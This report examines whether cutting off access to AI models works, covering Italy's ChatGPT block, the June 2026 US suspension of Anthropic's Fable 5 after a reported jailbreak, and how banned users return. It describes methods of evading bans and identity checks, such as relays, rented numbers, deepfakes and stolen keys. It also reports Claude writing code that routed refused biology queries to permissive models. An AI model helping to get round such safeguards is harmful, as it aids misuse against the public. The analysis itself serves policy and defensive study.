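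Circumvention complicates all of these numbers. If one in three Italian developers kept using ChatGPT through a VPN, a true loss of 9% among the rest would show up as 6% for the whole group. Bonabi and colleagues checked for this by rerunning their analysis on the first week alone, assuming that few people had a VPN by then. The loss was 8.7%, which they considered similar enough to the main result to conclude that VPNs had not distorted it.

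This check is weaker than they suggest. Growing circumvention would produce a larger loss in the first week, although the gap between 8.7% and 6.4% is within the margin of error. More importantly, searches for VPNs peaked on the first working day, so there was circumvention in the first week too. The 2024 paper notes one limit on circumvention, that many employers forbid VPNs and Tor on their machines. Some Italians could probably reach ChatGPT at home but not at work.

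### From ordinary users to determined ones

Most of the Italians in these studies found ChatGPT useful and could have waited four weeks, yet many looked for a way around the block on the first working day. People who earn a living from online fraud have a stronger reason to look, so blocking a country based only on users' apparent location is unlikely to stop determined misusers.

The evidence does not show what share of determined misusers would get around a shutdown, or what share of ordinary Italians did. The search data may miss determined misusers entirely, because someone who already hides their location doesn't need to search for how to do it.

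The Italian block was also easier to get around than a ban on an individual. OpenAI had nothing against any particular user, so it had no reason to look for those who returned. A person banned for fraud may need a new account, phone number and payment card, or a reseller proxy, an intermediary that passes on requests from people the provider has banned or does not serve. The provider may also recognize the person's pattern of use. Ordinary Italians' success in getting around the block, whatever its extent, is therefore weak evidence of how well these extra barriers work.

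### An order about foreign nationals

In June 2026, using a VPN could not restore access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, because the models were switched off everywhere. Anthropic had released both on June 9, built on the same underlying model. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to trusted partners in Project Glasswing, a defensive cybersecurity program. Anthropic says Mythos 5 can find and exploit software flaws better than any other model and nearly all human experts.

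Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) records that a government letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday, June 12. The company was already in a dispute with the Pentagon over military use of its models when Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered it to stop exporting both models to any destination and to all foreign nationals. According to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), his stated worry was that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could deploy them.

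American export rules treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as a "deemed export". The order therefore covered a French engineer in California as well as one in Paris, and it covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. US citizens could lawfully have kept using both models.

The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company "had no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time". It therefore switched off both models for everyone. A provider can estimate where a connection comes from and see which country issued a payment card, but neither shows citizenship. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* concludes that AI companies now need to consider whether to check their users' nationality.

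The government did not publish the order, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. But a US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent it, as Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports.

Accounts of when the shutdown ended differ by a day because the government lifted its controls the day before Anthropic turned the models back on. Anthropic's notice confirms this order. Software developer Willison (2026) published the same start and end dates, citing the standing instructions that Anthropic later gave its models.

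| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| June 9 | Anthropic releases Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
| June 12 | The Commerce Department issues its order, and Anthropic switches off both models |
| June 26 | The department lets listed organizations use Mythos 5 again |
| June 30 | The department lifts its controls on both models |
| July 1 | Anthropic restores access |

### The disputed security finding

The order followed a report by Amazon researchers who had found a jailbreak, a way to get past some of Fable 5's safeguards. The jailbreak led the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them.

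On the day of the order, Anthropic objected that the government had given it only verbal evidence. Anthropic described the technique as little more than asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix the flaws. Over the next two weeks, it repeated the test on other models. Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, could identify the same vulnerabilities. All eight models that Anthropic tried, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration.

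Anthropic had an interest in this result because it wanted its product back on sale, but the claim is specific, and other people can test the models involved. If the claim is right, the jailbreak gave an attacker nothing new. That would not make Fable 5 harmless, because it is the same underlying model as Mythos 5 with different safeguards, and a gap in those safeguards might have led to something worse.

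The answer depends on how much the jailbreak unlocked. A narrow jailbreak unlocks one behavior, while a universal one unlocks a whole class of them. Anthropic says that testers spent thousands of hours on Fable 5 before its release without finding a universal jailbreak, and that it deliberately blocks many harmless requests as a margin of safety. By its account, the Amazon technique unlocked only requests within that margin. It also argues that every company's models have narrow jailbreaks, so recalling models over them would stop nearly all new releases. Its notice adds that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's own testing body, found the safeguards "extraordinarily strong".

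The government has not given a detailed public answer. Lutnick's stated concern about foreign military intelligence is different from a concern about jailbreaks, and evidence that other models can find the same bugs does not resolve his concern. A foreign agency might have wanted Mythos 5 for abilities no other model had, although only vetted partners could use it.

No agreed standard existed for how bad a jailbreak must be before a company or government acts. Anthropic has since proposed scoring each jailbreak on how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easy it is to use and how easily others could find it. If Anthropic's tests are right, the Amazon technique would score low on added ability.

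### Who lost access, and what they could use instead

Anthropic said Fable 5 was available to hundreds of millions of people, but it had been out for only three days, so few could have come to depend on it. Anthropic's other models and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 kept working. OpenAI's newest model, GPT-5.6, was harder to get because the government had asked the company to limit it to vetted partners (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). For most customers, the shutdown therefore meant going back to a slightly older model.

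Security teams lost more. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* reports that Anthropic had opened Mythos to more than 150 organizations earlier in June. More than a hundred technology and security executives, including some from Adobe, Zoom and Google, asked the administration to lift the ban, writing that it had "taken the best models away from defenders" without any real risk to justify it. They were well placed to judge the effect on defenders, but they were partly guessing about the risk, since the government had published neither the order nor its evidence. No one has published a count of the flaws that went unfixed in those weeks.

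The shutdown probably prevented little misuse of the kind Amazon had demonstrated, because anyone who wanted that help could get it from models that stayed on. Only Mythos 5's ability had no substitute, and nearly everyone who had access to it was a vetted defender. The shutdown could have been worthwhile if a foreign agency had gained access to a partner's account, or if someone had found a much worse jailbreak, but no evidence of either has emerged. Three days of use before the shutdown is also too short a baseline to show a change in attacks, even if someone had been counting them.

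Mythos, the model with fewer safeguards, returned first. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes a letter of June 26 that removed the license requirement for organizations named in an annex and for the foreign employees of those organizations and of Anthropic. Fortune (2026) reports that the first users were a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers, and that Fable 5 stayed off. This allowlist avoided the problem that had forced the full shutdown, because Anthropic now had to check a user's employer, which it already knew, rather than the user's nationality.

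Fable 5 came back with a new classifier, a smaller AI system that monitors conversations and blocks dangerous requests. The classifier stops the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time, and the older Opus 4.8 answers the blocked requests instead. It also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, a drawback that remained after the shutdown ended.

### Graded steps short of a shutdown

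*Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023), a report from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, had described most of these measures three years earlier. It borrowed from the way security teams handle computer break-ins and set out five kinds of response for a developer whose model proves dangerous after release, with full shutdown as the last. They compare with the events of June 2026 as follows.

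| Response | Example from the framework | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Restrict certain users | Block a person or group | The order demanded this, but Anthropic could not do it by nationality; the June 26 letter did it by organization |
| Limit how often people can use the model | Cap outputs per hour | No reported use |
| Restrict what the model can do | Filter its outputs | New classifier on Fable 5 |
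| Restrict what people may use it for | Prohibit high-stakes uses | Mythos 5 was already for defensive security only |
| Shut the model down | Remove it from the market | June 12 to July 1 |

The episode followed the list of options almost in reverse, starting with a shutdown, then access for approved users only, then a filter. O'Brien and colleagues wanted developers to prepare the milder options in advance so they could use them quickly. Anthropic had prepared several, including filters and a rule that it keeps Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days to help it find jailbreaks, but it could not use any of them to carry out an order that depended on citizenship.

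The framework also predicts that shutdowns will be costly because customers come to depend on a model. A company may also hesitate to restrict access for fear of lawsuits or damage to its reputation. The framework therefore recommends that developers write the right to restrict access into their contracts, arrange fallback systems and exempt customers whose work affects safety. In one of its invented scenarios, a company learns from journalists that a foreign group is using its model for political destabilization. The company cuts the hourly limit for everyone except approved emergency services and energy companies, and needs several months to lift the restriction.

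The June 2026 shutdown only partly supports the prediction. The defenders' letter shows that some customers minded a great deal. But the government left Anthropic no choice, so the company was not deciding whether the harm to customers was worth it, and the model had been on sale for only three days, which gave customers little time to become dependent on it. Italy's loss of ChatGPT in 2023 is a better test, because the service had been available there for four months. Programmers' output fell by somewhere between nothing measurable and about 6%, depending on the study. Companies that now build AI into their own products would probably lose more than those programmers did when they lost a chatbot.

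O'Brien and colleagues limit their advice to hosted models, since the same restrictions are largely unenforceable on open-weight ones.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

Six weeks after the order, U.S. Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, proposed writing this kind of response into law with the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026). It would apply to companies that earn at least $500 million a year from an AI system offered through a hosted service or similar connection, if the computing power used to develop the system would cost more than $100 million.

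Within 90 days of enactment, the Department of Homeland Security would have to write a rule requiring these companies to be able to stop a model from running, cut off users' access, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the system down. In writing the rule, the department would have to consider, but would not have to adopt, a "graduated deployment-corrections framework", with slower service, disabled features and a switch to a backup or earlier version as options short of shutdown. It would also have to weigh the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure.

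The emergency power is narrower. After consulting the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence, the department could order a company to act once it determines that a "covered incident" has occurred. The term covers a system that interferes with a lawful shutdown instruction, hides its abilities or actions from monitors, or escapes its operators' control. It also covers conduct that a developer or operator did not intend and that kills at least 10 people or does at least $100 million in damage. A company would have 48 hours to ask for reconsideration but would have to obey in the meantime. The request would fail if the department did not answer within five days. The company could also go to a federal appeals court within 60 days of the order. Penalties could reach $20 million a day for disobeying an emergency order and $2 million for breaking the other rules.

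These powers target AI systems that malfunction more than customers who misuse them. A criminal's use of a model to cause a disaster might fall under the clause on unintended conduct, because the developer did not intend the harm, though the wording is unclear. Ordinary fraud would fall far below the threshold. For smaller abuses, the bill requires only that a company be able to suspend accounts that risk breaking the law or its terms of service, which large providers of hosted models can already do.

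PYMNTS's *House Bill Seeks DHS Authority to Throttle Rogue AI Systems* reports that the sponsors pointed to the June 12 episode when they introduced the bill. The emergency power does not fit that episode well, because it covers neither a narrow jailbreak nor the fear that a foreign agency might use a model. The bill also leaves in place the export controls that the Commerce Department used. A supporter quoted by Rep. Lieu's office argued that no law guarantees that companies can shut their systems down. Anthropic had just shown that it could, on the evening the order arrived, but it had no way to remove some users and keep the rest. The bill's requirement to suspend identified accounts would help only if someone had already identified them.

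The bill would improve on the procedure behind the June order. Anthropic had argued that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in law. Under the bill, the department would have to report to Congress on each emergency order, and companies would have a set route of appeal. The U.S. House recorded the bill as H.R. 9917 on July 23, 2026. It will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the current term ends in early January 2027.

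## What banned users of AI services do next

Companies that run hosted models routinely suspend the accounts of people who misuse them, and several, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, publish reports on the people they catch. The most detailed recent report, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026, including espionage, fraud, propaganda and weapons research. Outside researchers have also studied the market that sells access to people the providers don't serve. Many of the users described in these sources came back after a ban, sometimes within days, while others settled for a weaker model.

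### From suspicion to a ban

Some investigations start with a classifier. In May 2026 Anthropic's biology classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application that proposed altering the mosquito-borne chikungunya virus in ways that affected how it spreads and evades the immune system. Anthropic opened a wider investigation because the applicants planned to do the work at a military institute. The company also searches account metadata (information other than what the user writes) for signs that an account belongs to a network of resellers. Other investigations start with tips from outsiders, such as one about a propagandist in the Central African Republic from a project that tracks Russia's Wagner mercenaries.

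Misusers often spread their work over many accounts, so banning one achieves little. Anthropic tries to trace groups of suspicious accounts to one organization and ban them all. In one biology case, the user logged in through the same proxies as an account farm that Anthropic had already banned. After a ban, the company writes detection rules based on the user's habits so that it can recognize them if they return. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) describes an earlier example, in which the company banned a criminal who had used Claude against at least 17 organizations and then started building a classifier for that kind of extortion.

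If an account appears to resell Claude or to operate from a country Anthropic doesn't serve, such as China, Russia or Iran, Anthropic can require the user to verify their identity, and it bans accounts that fail. Since April 2026, the check has required a government photo ID and a live selfie. An AI provider with millions of users checks most of them only after something looks wrong, whereas a spyware vendor with a few dozen government customers can vet them before it sells anything.

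### Distillation campaigns that outlasted bans

The largest figures concern distillation. Anthropic does not offer Claude in China, but it identified seven Chinese AI companies as the source of campaigns to harvest Claude's answers. It reports the number of exchanges (a request and its answer) for five of them.

| Company | Fake accounts | Exchanges | Period in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | nearly 5,000 in the first of two pools | over 151 million | May to July |
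| Moonshot AI | 5,380 | over 23 million | May to July |
| DeepSeek | not given | over 12.1 million | 14 days in July |
| Zhipu | 273 | over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July |
| Xiaomi | over 1,500 | over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April |

Operators linked to Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models, reached Claude through two main pools of accounts. When Anthropic banned the first pool, the operators quickly moved their traffic to the second. At the peak, they had nearly 3 million exchanges a day with Claude through more than 3,500 accounts. Some of the accounts also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, so the companies were apparently buying access from the same suppliers.

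An earlier count suggests that the campaign grew despite Anthropic's efforts. *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (Uren, 2026) describes a June letter to US lawmakers in which Anthropic attributed 28.8 million exchanges and more than 25,000 fraudulent accounts to Alibaba between April 22 and June 5, or about 640,000 exchanges a day. If the two counts measure the same thing, at least 122 million of the 151 million exchanges came after June 5, or more than 2 million a day. Anthropic may also have traced older traffic to Alibaba after it wrote the letter, in which case the increase was smaller. Anthropic has not published the date of the ban, so outsiders cannot compare traffic just before and just after it.

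Moonshot secretly passed some of its customers' requests to Claude and presented the answers as the work of its own Kimi model. Over ten days it sent almost 300,000 requests through its 5,380 accounts, an average of fewer than six per account per day. An ordinary customer might send that many, so a provider that looks only for heavy users would miss these accounts. Alibaba's accounts each averaged about 850 exchanges a day at the peak, which is much easier to notice.

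Some companies obtained model outputs through other people's accounts. SenseTime bought transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude from data vendors. MiniMax set up a reseller proxy through a shell company that does not disclose the connection. Anthropic believes MiniMax did this to collect the proxy customers' exchanges with American models. A provider can ban the accounts that supply such a business, but the transcripts already sold remain useful for training.

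Anthropic has therefore also tried to make Claude's answers less useful to a student model. Distillers especially want the reasoning a model produces on the way to an answer, and Claude now shows only a summary of it. One company responded by testing more than 12,000 requests, each with a different method of extracting the full reasoning. Most failed, but the company then used the successful methods in a larger campaign. Anthropic has since added more restrictions for new API accounts.

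OpenAI has the same problem. It disclosed a distillation campaign involving more than 15,000 accounts, according to The News International's *ChatGPT under attack?* (2026).

### Smaller operators

The chikungunya case is Anthropic's clearest account of a return. The applicants were using a platform that served dozens of life scientists in countries where Anthropic does not offer Claude. The platform sent their requests through relay computers in the United States and used a service that retains no data, which hid what they were asking. In May 2026 Anthropic banned all the accounts it had connected to the platform and worked with partners to take down the relays.

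The operator regained access within days. Within weeks it was developing the platform using consumer subscriptions under new identities, and the scientists were still reaching Claude through partner companies that retain no data. The operator also changed the platform so that biology questions Claude would refuse went to more permissive models. Claude wrote much of the code for this change because the operator had described it as a fix for excessive refusals.

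Other users prepare for bans. One person in Bangladesh rotated through 29 Claude accounts while producing fake news for livestreams. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes a Chinese group whose plans for its Facebook operations included backup accounts and ways to hide the connections between its accounts from the platform. OpenAI doesn't allow access from China, and the group reached ChatGPT through VPNs.

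Banned users may also use several providers at once. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes a likely Russian propaganda operation that returned and used ChatGPT to write prompts apparently meant for other companies' video models. OpenAI also noticed repeat activity in Kenya and alerted Anthropic, which found an operator using Claude to write batches of 50 political posts. Losing one account disrupts such a user less because their accounts with other providers keep working.

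In August 2026, OpenAI banned the accounts of a scam operation in Poipet, Cambodia, and blocked new registrations to try to keep it from returning, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI says it stopped an Asian scam campaign hijacking ChatGPT*. Such a block only stops sign-ups that the provider can recognize.

A ban can also come after the user has finished the work. A consultant in Mali used Claude to build a surveillance platform covering about 25 million SIM cards for the state intelligence service. Anthropic's ban ended the consultant's use of Claude for design work, but the platform kept working because it runs on local computers with its own AI models.

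### Running on someone else's key

An API key is a code that a customer's software sends with each request so that the provider knows whom to bill. Anyone who steals the key can use the model at the customer's expense, and the traffic looks to the provider like the customer's. Anthropic stresses that in its cases the thieves took keys from customers and did not break into Anthropic's systems.

Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding payment, took keys from several victims. One attacker used a stolen key for about three weeks to attack other organizations, including a French retail chain. A French-speaking activist used only stolen keys in a month-long campaign against European political parties, media and think tanks, targeting 42 organizations and getting into at least 14. The campaign's software switched between keys, so its requests blended in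 with those of the legitimate owners.

Banning is a poor remedy for stolen keys because the account belongs to a victim. Canceling the key may stop the customer's own products from working until someone installs a new key, but if the provider waits to be sure, the attacker can keep using the stolen one. A thief who still has access to the victim's computers can also take the replacement. Anthropic describes malware that monitored infected devices for new logins and sent them to the attackers.

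Some thieves pose as resellers. A Russian- and Ukrainian-speaking group offered cheap access to Claude, secretly gave its customers a different model, and stole their Anthropic logins to sell to other resellers. The group thus passed accounts from people trying to get around the rules to others doing the same.

### The reseller market

Replacement accounts are easy to get partly because so many people other than misusers want them. Zilan Qian, a researcher at the Oxford China Policy Lab, described China's market for reseller proxies, which developers there call transfer stations, in a 2026 article for the newsletter ChinaTalk. Their customers include professors, students, software engineers and hobbyists, who typically pay one yuan for a dollar's worth of use, 70% to 90% below the official price.

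The market has three layers. Upstream suppliers register or buy accounts in bulk and provide the phone numbers, payment cards and identity documents that sign-up requires. In the middle, the transfer station forwards customers' requests to the provider and replaces accounts before the provider flags them. Downstream, developers and companies use the access, and smaller sellers repackage it. Few businesses operate in more than one or two layers, so when a provider shuts down one transfer station, its suppliers and customers remain. Qian writes that a replacement can be running within hours.

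The suppliers have found a response to nearly every check that she describes.

| Anthropic's check | The market's response |
|---|---|
| Block on users in China | Servers abroad that forward requests |
| Phone number | Services that rent foreign numbers |
| Foreign payment card and address | Card merchants |
| Photo ID and live selfie | Fake documents, deepfakes, or real people recruited to pass the check |

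Anthropic also barred companies with majority owners in unsupported regions in September 2025. Qian describes no response to that rule, but MiniMax's undisclosed shell company looks like a response to it. In the last and most laborious response in the table, agents travel to lower-income countries in Africa or Latin America to find people willing to verify an account in person. Qian gives no price for this service. The nearest comparison is an older black market where iris scans collected in Cambodia and Kenya for the identity project Worldcoin sold for under $30 each.

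Transfer stations can charge so little because they share one subscription among several customers, use up free trial credits and sometimes buy accounts opened with stolen cards. They may also substitute a cheaper model. Some Chinese developers say the real profit is in selling records of customers' conversations, though Qian could not confirm how common this is. She relied partly on informal conversations and public discussions, so the exact prices and the speed of replacement are less certain than the structure of the market.

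Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (May 2026) describes a hacking group linked to China that tried to use a script to register premium AI accounts and immediately cancel them. Another China-linked group pooled accounts from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI behind one relay. Google concludes that these methods help protect attackers from bans. It disables the accounts it finds and recommends that providers look for network signals that point to the relays.

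Uren expects government attempts to disrupt this market to have little effect, because the market is profitable and most of its customers have nothing to do with distillation. He finds penalties on specific companies more promising. Alibaba, for instance, trades on the New York Stock Exchange and does business in the United States. But in June 2026 the US government held back from adding more than 100 Chinese companies to a trade blacklist because it did not want to worsen relations with Beijing.

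### What the buyers receive

A banned user who turns to a reseller may not get the model they paid for. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) audited what they call shadow APIs, services that sell indirect access to restricted models without disclosing its source. They found 17 of these services, with addresses that appeared in the code of 187 academic papers, and closely tested three popular ones. Each sold access to eight models, for a total of 24 products.

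In a fingerprint test, the researchers sent each product carefully designed questions and compared the replies with those of known models. Eleven of the 24 failed, three more differed substantially from the official versions, and the other ten showed no clear problem. The quality could also be much worse. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 83.82% on a set of medical questions through the official API and about 37% through each of the three services.

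These results do not show that 46% of all resold access is fake. The three services may not be typical of the other 14, and a fingerprint match is probabilistic. A service can also switch models from day to day, so a product that passed may have failed later. The researchers do not claim to know whether the operators meant to deceive anyone.

Still, a ban can leave a user worse off even if they appear to be back within a day. Someone who thinks they have regained a top model may be getting answers from a cheap one and might not notice on simple tasks. This substitution probably hinders misuse that needs a very capable model. It may not help when the substitute has weaker safeguards, and in some of the researchers' safety tests the resold products gave answers nearly twice as harmful as the official ones. The services were also unstable, and four of the 17 had closed by the time the researchers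 finished their paper. Individuals with no verifiable identity ran 15 of the 17.

### How fast a ban has to be

A banned user who always returns alternates between working and waiting for a new account. Over many such cycles:

share of time active = days to detection ÷ (days to detection + days to replace the account)

"Days to detection" here means the time from the start of misuse on an account until the ban. If the provider takes 21 days, about as long as the ShinyHunters affiliate used one stolen key, and the user needs one day to find a replacement, the user is active for 21 of every 22 days, or 95% of the time. If detection takes one day and replacement still takes one day, the share falls to 50%.

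Faster detection helps, but it has to be very fast to keep a banned user out most of the time. If the user can replace an account in one day, the provider would have to ban each account within about 2 hours and 40 minutes to limit the user to having access 10% of the time. The provider could also reach 10% by detecting misuse within a day and making new accounts take nine days to get. If detection took 21 days, replacement would have to take 189 days.

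Faster detection also raises the user's costs. A user who takes a day to replace each banned account needs about 17 accounts a year if the provider bans each one after 21 days, and about 183 if it bans each one after a day. At a hypothetical $30 per account, the yearly bill would rise from about $500 to about $5,500. That might discourage a lone activist, but it would be a trivial expense for a company the size of Alibaba.

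The formula overstates how well bans work when users keep spare accounts. Alibaba's operators had a second pool of accounts ready, so their replacement time was close to zero and their share of time active was close to 100%, however quickly Anthropic banned the first pool. Users may also lose little work in a ban. One Chinese-speaking hacking group saved its target lists, stolen passwords and instructions between sessions, so it could probably have continued its work from a new account.

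How long an account stays active is also a rough measure of harm. ShinyHunters affiliates went from one stolen login to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours, so even a ban on the first day comes too late for an attack like that. A distillation campaign needs millions of answers, so every day without access reduces what the company behind it collects. Bans are therefore likely to work better against slow misuse that depends on volume than against quick theft.

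### Users who had to settle for less

Zhipu wanted to train its models on the computer security skills of Anthropic's Fable 5, but the model's safeguards disrupted its attempts and it eventually gave up. Its employees switched to the older Claude Opus 4.6 and to the leading model of another US company, because they judged the safeguards on both to be weaker. Anthropic's safeguards partly succeeded, since Zhipu lost access to the ability it wanted most. The switch also shows that a company's older models can undercut the protection on its newest one.

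In another case, a researcher in a country Anthropic doesn't serve spent weeks planning experiments to adapt bird flu to mammals. The classifiers on stronger models block this kind of work, so the whole project stayed on Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Haiku 4.5, which are among Anthropic's weakest models. Anthropic judged that these models gave mostly clerical help, but the researcher exchanged thousands of messages with them and might have turned to another company's model or one they could run themselves.

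A Russian-speaking criminal group tried to get access to a Claude model that Anthropic had not yet released. The group stole API keys from one AI vendor and then attacked about 30 AI companies in around four days. It tried more than a dozen routes to the model, and all of them failed. The group's usual methods did not work because resellers had no accounts to sell for an unreleased model.

Anthropic found misuse of Fable or Mythos models in only one of its cases, which involved distillation. That is encouraging, but the June shutdown left misusers little time to use Fable 5 before the period covered ended in August. Any misuse that Anthropic failed to notice would also be missing from its cases.

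### What providers can know about their own bans

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI publishes the share of banned misusers who return. A provider could not easily calculate it, and any count is likely to be too low, because some users return in a better disguise and go undetected. The published cases probably include more persistent operators than average, because those operators make more interesting stories. Anthropic chose notable and novel cases for its report and says they aren't typical.

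Success is also hard to define. In its weapons cases, Anthropic calls an operation disrupted once it has banned every account it could link to the people involved, even if they have another account that it failed to link. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in how lawmakers see distillation, and has asked them to penalize the companies responsible.

Even so, several of Anthropic's admissions are more credible because they work against its own interest. It reports that the chikungunya platform returned within days, that Claude helped a Chinese security bureau across many sessions, and that its safeguards let through many requests to build surveillance tools. Outsiders have also confirmed some details. In July 2026 Microsoft published its own report on the hotel Wi-Fi attacks that Anthropic attributes to a Russian espionage group, though that report confirms only the attacks and not the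 effect of a ban.

Another weakness is that each company sees only part of an operation. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) says that misusers seldom use only one platform and sometimes use more than one AI model. In October 2026 the company banned accounts behind a Russian operation in Latin America that had used ChatGPT mainly to write reports to a superior. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) explains that OpenAI mostly did not see the operators use its models to create their campaign material. The bans may therefore have disrupted the operation's internal reporting more than its propaganda.

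Estimating what would have happened without a ban is even harder. The two Chinese operations that OpenAI described in June had attracted little or no attention from real users. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes a campaign that promoted a fake think tank and also reached relatively small audiences. If few people were reading the material, removing the accounts could not have prevented much harm.

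Providers could improve this evidence by sharing their findings. OpenAI's tip about Kenya led Anthropic to an operator it might otherwise have missed. If the companies regularly checked each other's lists of banned operators, they could estimate how many each had overlooked. They could also publish how long each misuser was active before the ban and whether anyone connected to the case came back within, say, six months.

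### Stricter identity checks and who pays for them

The formula implies that accounts should be made slower and more expensive to replace, and identity checks are the obvious way to do it. Getting a new face and a new document for every account is harder than getting a new email address. But Anthropic began photo and selfie checks in April 2026, and Alibaba's campaign still peaked between May and July. The checks are selective, so many of the accounts may never have faced one. Qian mentions in her acknowledgments that she could still use Claude from mainland China through a VPN without triggering a check.

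Checking everyone would close that gap, but millions of people who have done nothing wrong would have to give a company their identity documents and an image of their face. Some have no suitable document or have good reason not to share one. A dissident, for example, might want to use an AI service without leaving a record. People who sell images of their faces on the black market also take a risk they may not understand. Qian warns that buyers can reuse the images to open fraudulent bank accounts or make deepfakes, and that the person pictured may face the legal consequences.

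Even accurate detection produces many mistakes when misusers are rare. Suppose a service has 10 million accounts, 10,000 of them used by misusers. A system that catches 90% of the misusers and wrongly flags one in a thousand other users would flag 9,000 misusers and 9,990 innocent users. If the provider bans every flagged account, more than half of the bans are wrong. If it asks for identification first, most innocent users can clear themselves, but they give up some privacy. These numbers are invented, and the providers' reports give no error rates or counts of successful appeals.

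Real cases are often ambiguous. Anthropic connected nine accounts to a small Russian group developing software for attack drones, but eight of the accounts had been used only for ordinary freelance work. Its biology cases involved working scientists, and it does not claim that they meant harm.

Privacy protections can also hide misuse. The chikungunya platform used a service that retains no customer data, which many businesses have good reason to want. Anthropic now argues that safe access to the most powerful biology models will require some data retention, evidence of each user's institution, and programs that admit only verified users. This resembles Ukraine's allowlist for Starlink terminals, but affiliation with a reputable laboratory is weaker evidence of trustworthiness than a soldier's registration. Several of the researchers Anthropic banned worked for real institutions, and their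 affiliations were part of the company's concern.

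## AI models running on the buyer's own machines

In April 2024 Microsoft released the language model WizardLM 2 on Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. The company soon deleted it because it had not tested the model for toxic output. By then others had downloaded the weights and reposted them. Anyone with a copy could keep using the model, whereas a banned user of a hosted model at least has to find a new account.

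Microsoft could not withdraw its permission either (Gagnon, Benjamin and colleagues, 2024, *On the Modification and Revocation of Open Source Licenses*). It had released the model under the Apache license, a common open-source license that a developer can't take back after granting it. People who had the model could lawfully keep using it and pass it on.

Downloaded model weights run without contacting the developer, so deleting the download page or changing its license doesn't affect existing copies. Deletion stops only new downloads, and only until someone reposts the model. Hosting sites can remove reposted copies, but Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, warn that use restrictions don't reliably carry over when people modify a model and upload the result. Their framework is a joint project of Concordia AI, a safety organization, and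 Z.AI, the Chinese developer also known as Zhipu.

Tse and colleagues describe releasing weights as "one-directional". A company can publish a closed model's weights at any time but can't take them back. The provider of a hosted model can fix a flaw for every user at once, while a fix to an open-weight model reaches only the people who choose to install it, and someone exploiting the flaw won't. So even if a developer learns exactly who is misusing an open-weight model, it has almost no effective way to cut them off.

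### Licenses that a developer could revoke

Gagnon and colleagues propose a family of "Modifiable" licenses, marked with an M. A developer who released a model under "M-Apache 2.0" instead of ordinary Apache 2.0 could later require everyone to move to a newer version, forbid particular uses, or end the license altogether.

To keep developers from abusing this power, the proposal sets four conditions:

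- The change must apply to all users in the same situation, so a developer can't single out one company.
- The developer must act in good faith to prevent harm or legal liability. It can't use the power to start charging fees or to hurt a competitor.
- Anyone who has passed the model on must pass on the change too.
- Users must get a reasonable period to comply.

The proposal illustrates this with a hypothetical model that analyzes how people move, which a developer releases to help prevent workplace accidents. The developer later learns that others are using the model for mass surveillance. The developer could ban that use for everyone and give users 30 days to stop, or revoke the license if it saw too many possible abuses. Revocation would also take the model away from employers using it to prevent accidents.

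A developer has to choose such a license before release, so it can't help with WizardLM 2 or any other model already released under an ordinary license. Legally, new restrictions must be specific enough for users to know whether they are breaking them, which rules out a ban on "evil purposes". Gagnon and colleagues concede that changing the license files alone would probably not reach every downstream user.

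The larger weakness, which also limits Meta's Llama license, is that ending a license doesn't stop the software. A large company would probably comply anyway, because its lawyers check what software it uses and it has money to lose. A criminal already committing fraud has little reason to obey a license. Revocation would therefore work best on careless but law-abiding users. For example, a hospital running an outdated model with a known bias would probably replace it if its license were revoked.

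### The Pentagon's fear of a wartime shutdown

An AI company can also install a model on a customer's network without publishing the weights. The company then knows who has the model but may have no connection to it. Anthropic's 2026 dispute with the Pentagon centered on how much control a seller keeps over a model installed this way.

The Defense Department, now called the Department of War, first used Claude for military operations in 2024, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the department in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon's supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). The contract prohibited using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans.

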